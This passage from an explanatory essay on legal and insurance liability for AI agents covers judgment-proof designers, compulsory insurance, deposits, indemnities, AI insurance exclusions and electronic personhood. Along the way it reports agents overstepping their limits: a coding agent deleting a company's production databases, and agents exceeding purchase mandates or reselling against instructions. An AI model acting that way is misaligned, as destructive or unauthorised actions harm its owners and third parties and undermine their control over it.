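Suppose the designer in the example has only $200,000. A court can order it to pay $1,000,000, but it can lose no more than it has, so it expects to pay 1 per cent of $200,000, or $2,000. It will not spend $4,000 on the check to avoid an expected loss of $2,000. The check would be worthwhile to the designer only if it had at least $400,000 to lose. Without the check, a victim can recover at most a fifth of the loss.

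Economists call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem acute among firms that sell AI legal help, because many are young and have little money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a more general version, in which a firm that uses AI bears only a fraction of the harm its systems cause. Here the designer bears one fifth, so it takes only precautions that cost less than a fifth of the harm they prevent.

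A law could require the designer to buy insurance for the full $1,000,000. The designer would not buy it voluntarily, because an insurer would have to charge at least $10,000 to cover the agent without the check, and the designer's own risk is only $2,000. Once insurance is compulsory, the designer can save most of that premium by spending $4,000 on the check.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the check is there. If the insurer charges every designer the same premium, an insured designer has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers often respond with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. In the example, the deductible would have to be over $400,000 to make the check worthwhile, which is twice what the designer owns, so the insurer would have to inspect the agent instead.

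Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they cannot pay for the harm they cause. The studies also indicate that compulsory insurance can help. Trout works for an AI insurer but does not claim that insurance always makes firms safer. He expects it to help most where rare catastrophes harm strangers. When a product harms its buyers, the maker already has some reason to take care, because it could lose customers. He prefers a narrow requirement, covering catastrophic risks at a few large AI developers, to a broad and shallow one, so his proposal would do little about the small designer in the example.

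A deposit is simpler, since nobody has to price the risk. If the designer had to set aside $1,000,000, it would build in the check, and any victim could be sure of payment. But at 5 per cent interest, tying up that much money costs $50,000 a year, five times the expected harm. *Delegation Rights* suggests that only high-risk providers might have to post a bond or carry insurance before a platform admits their agents. Trout reports that economic theory doesn't establish whether asset requirements or insurance is better in general. Asset requirements may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad an accident is.

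The law could also make the platform pay whatever the designer cannot. The platform would face a 1 per cent chance of paying $800,000, an expected cost of $8,000. It would do better to spend $6,000 on screening, and better still to admit only agents that have had the $4,000 check. But it might exclude small designers altogether because checking them is too much trouble.

Dividing liability strictly by fault protects victims less well than joint and several liability does. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers of automated decision systems in certain discrimination cases. If a court in the example divided liability this way and found the designer and the platform equally at fault, each would owe half. The victim would get $500,000 from the platform but only $200,000 from the designer, leaving $300,000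 unpaid. Under joint and several liability, the victim could claim the whole sum from the platform, which would then have to try to recover the designer's half.

### How contracts move the loss again

Designers can undo much of this in their terms of service. If the terms cap what a designer owes a customer at one year's fees, say $3,000, a 1 per cent annual risk of a larger loss costs the designer only $30 a year on average. A clinic that accepts these terms in effect makes its designer judgment-proof, however rich the designer is.

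Such a limit does not bind the supplier, who never agreed to it, but the designer can still pass the supplier's loss on to the clinic through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss. If the clinic has promised to indemnify the designer against claims about the clinic's use of the agent, and the supplier wins $20,000 from the designer, the designer can collect that money from the clinic. The clinic then bears the loss, although it is the party least able to prevent it. A large hospital group might have enough bargaining power to demand the opposite promise from the designer.

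Agency law also provides an indemnity. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning and chooses a $150 courier over cheaper services. The choice was probably within the assistant's authority, so the employer has to reimburse the expense. If a firm that runs a purchasing agent counted as the clinic's legal agent, the clinic would cover the costs of doing what it asked, and the firm would bear the cost of an unauthorised sale. This seems a sensible starting point for a contract, because the clinic controls the instructions and the firm controls whether the software follows them.

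Payment systems can shift smaller losses from one party to another without a lawsuit. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank reverses a card payment and the merchant usually loses the money. Marketplaces offer similar protection, and Desai and Riedl mention an Amazon guarantee that covers buyers for up to $2,500. These systems work well when goods never arrive, but help less when an agent buys something its owner did not want. American law limits a consumer's liability for an unauthorised credit card charge to $50, but a charge counts as authorised if whoever used the card had actual or apparent authority. If a consumer gives an agent a card to buy one kettle and it buys two, the consumer may find it hard to persuade the bank that the second purchase was unauthorised.

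Making the merchant pay for an agent's mistaken order would usually be wrong, since the merchant cannot see what the owner wanted. A signed mandate shows the merchant what the owner has authorized. If it allows 100 boxes and the merchant accepts an order for 160, the merchant could have avoided the dispute by reading the mandate. If the order was within the mandate, the merchant could have done nothing more, and the loss should stay with the owner or the agent's designer. Operators of agent payment schemes could write this division of losses into their rules so that banks would not have to guess what each owner intended.

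### What insurers offered and what they excluded

Many business policies used to cover losses involving AI because they did not mention it. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, this "silent AI" coverage is starting to disappear. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, introduced three optional exclusions. The product liability form, *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. A second form removes coverage for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and the broadest form removes all of these from a general liability policy.

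Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the definition in the widest form, which covers any machine-based learning model that is "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". An agent that runs on a language model fits this definition but a proxy bidder that follows a fixed rule does not, so a business could lose cover by replacing the bidder with the agent. The forms would make little difference to the erased order book, because standard general liability policies already did not treat electronic data as property.

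Some insurers went further. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces. It was intended for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. A lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the three standard forms. Insurers that ask for permission to use an exclusion may not go on to use it. AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had filed, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. Jones Day (2026) says other policies, such as those for cyber risks or technology errors, may still cover some AI losses.

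Insurers are especially worried about simultaneous losses. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims every year. If all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is still 100, but there may be 99 years without a claim and one year with 10,000. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, cited by aicentral, said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but feared thousands of simultaneous claims from a shared model.

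Other insurers saw an opportunity. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Munich Re covers firms that design AI models and firms that use them. The specialist insurer Armilla tests models before it agrees to cover them, and declines anything related to medical diagnosis. For an extra charge, the broker Founder Shield can extend a policy to cover an AI system that orders too much stock, as happened to the café with its 1,000 crates of cups. One property company tried to insure its agent as an ordinary employee, but had to take a special policy instead.

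The insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy addresses agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, and it may cover misdirected transactions and third-party claims. As described, it comes close to covering the unauthorised sale in version A of the glove case, although few owners would claim for $60.

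Cyber insurance policies increasingly include AI, but *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a gap in them. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Cyber policies typically assume an intruder, but this agent belonged to the company and used valid credentials. The article also warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. A designer with such a policy may therefore be unable to compensate victims despite being insured.

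*Acting with AI* (2026) points out that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible, and that it can encourage carelessness unless it is tied to checks on how the agent works. Armilla's tests are one such check. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to test for it.

### Giving the agent its own money

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other long-term options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The list also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. As a liability rule, electronic personhood concerns who pays for damage, though the suggestion also provoked a debate about whether robots deserve rights. A company can own property and owe debts separately from its shareholders, and an agent with legal personality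 could likewise hold a fund to compensate its victims.

The main attraction of giving an agent its own fund is simplicity. If the clinic's agent had $50,000 of its own, the supplier could claim $20,000 from that fund without first finding out whether the clinic, the agent's builder or the model's developer had been careless. Other firms could check the fund before they dealt with the agent. The clinic could lose only what it had paid in, which might persuade a cautious owner to use an agent.

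Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. If the clinic transferred the agent's profits to its own account every evening and left $100 behind, the supplier could win its case against the agent but collect only $100.

Supporters of legal personality can reply that the law could require an agent to hold a minimum amount of capital and forbid its owner to withdraw it. Victims would then have money to claim, but the law could require the same deposit without making the agent a person. In the $1,000,000 example, a fund of $200,000 would leave victims as badly off as the poor designer did, while a fund of $1,000,000 would pay them in full. Personality would also limit the owner's losses, but owners can already get something similar by running an agent through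 a limited company. The proposal would be more useful for an agent whose owner nobody can find, but in that case there would be nobody to provide the capital.

Official bodies have mostly rejected legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament said in 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality, and UNCITRAL took the same position in the guide to its Model Law, published in 2025. Utah prohibited legal personhood for AI in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would do the same and bar AI systems from owning property.

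### Who should bear the $60 and the $360

Both sums only move between the two clinics. The Hand formula includes everyone's harm, so it gives no reason to spend money just to prevent such a transfer. The resale can also cause losses that nobody recovers, such as cancelled appointments and the time distrustful owners spend counting boxes.

In version A, the designer should pay the $60. Suppose correcting the agent's measure of profit costs $5,000, and without the correction one clinic in 200 cancels appointments worth $1,000 each year. With 2,000 customers, that is $10,000 of harm a year, so the correction is worth making, and no clinic could make it alone. But nobody sues over $60, so the designer might never have to pay. A promise of automatic refunds would solve this, as would a marketplace that reimbursed its members and billed the designer for a hundred claims at once. An owner that had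 switched off a clear buyer-only setting, however, should pay the $60 itself.

It is harder to decide who should get the $360 in version B. Shapira and colleagues mention a proposal that courts make AI developers give up profits gained unjustly at other people's expense. The $360 went to the first clinic, so the proposal would not cover any of the money unless the designer took a share of its customers' gains. If the marketplace forbade resale, the first clinic should pass the $360 on to the second. The first clinic would then have its 100 boxes for $800, as if its agent had followed instructions. On an exchange where speculation is normal, the second clinic should bear the loss, as it would if a human trader had bought first.

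The marketplace could have prevented the transfer more cheaply than anyone else, by limiting each clinic's order. But if it had to refund every buyer who paid a reseller's margin, it would probably ban useful resales too. It should pay the $360 only if it had promised its members a ban on resale and failed to enforce it.
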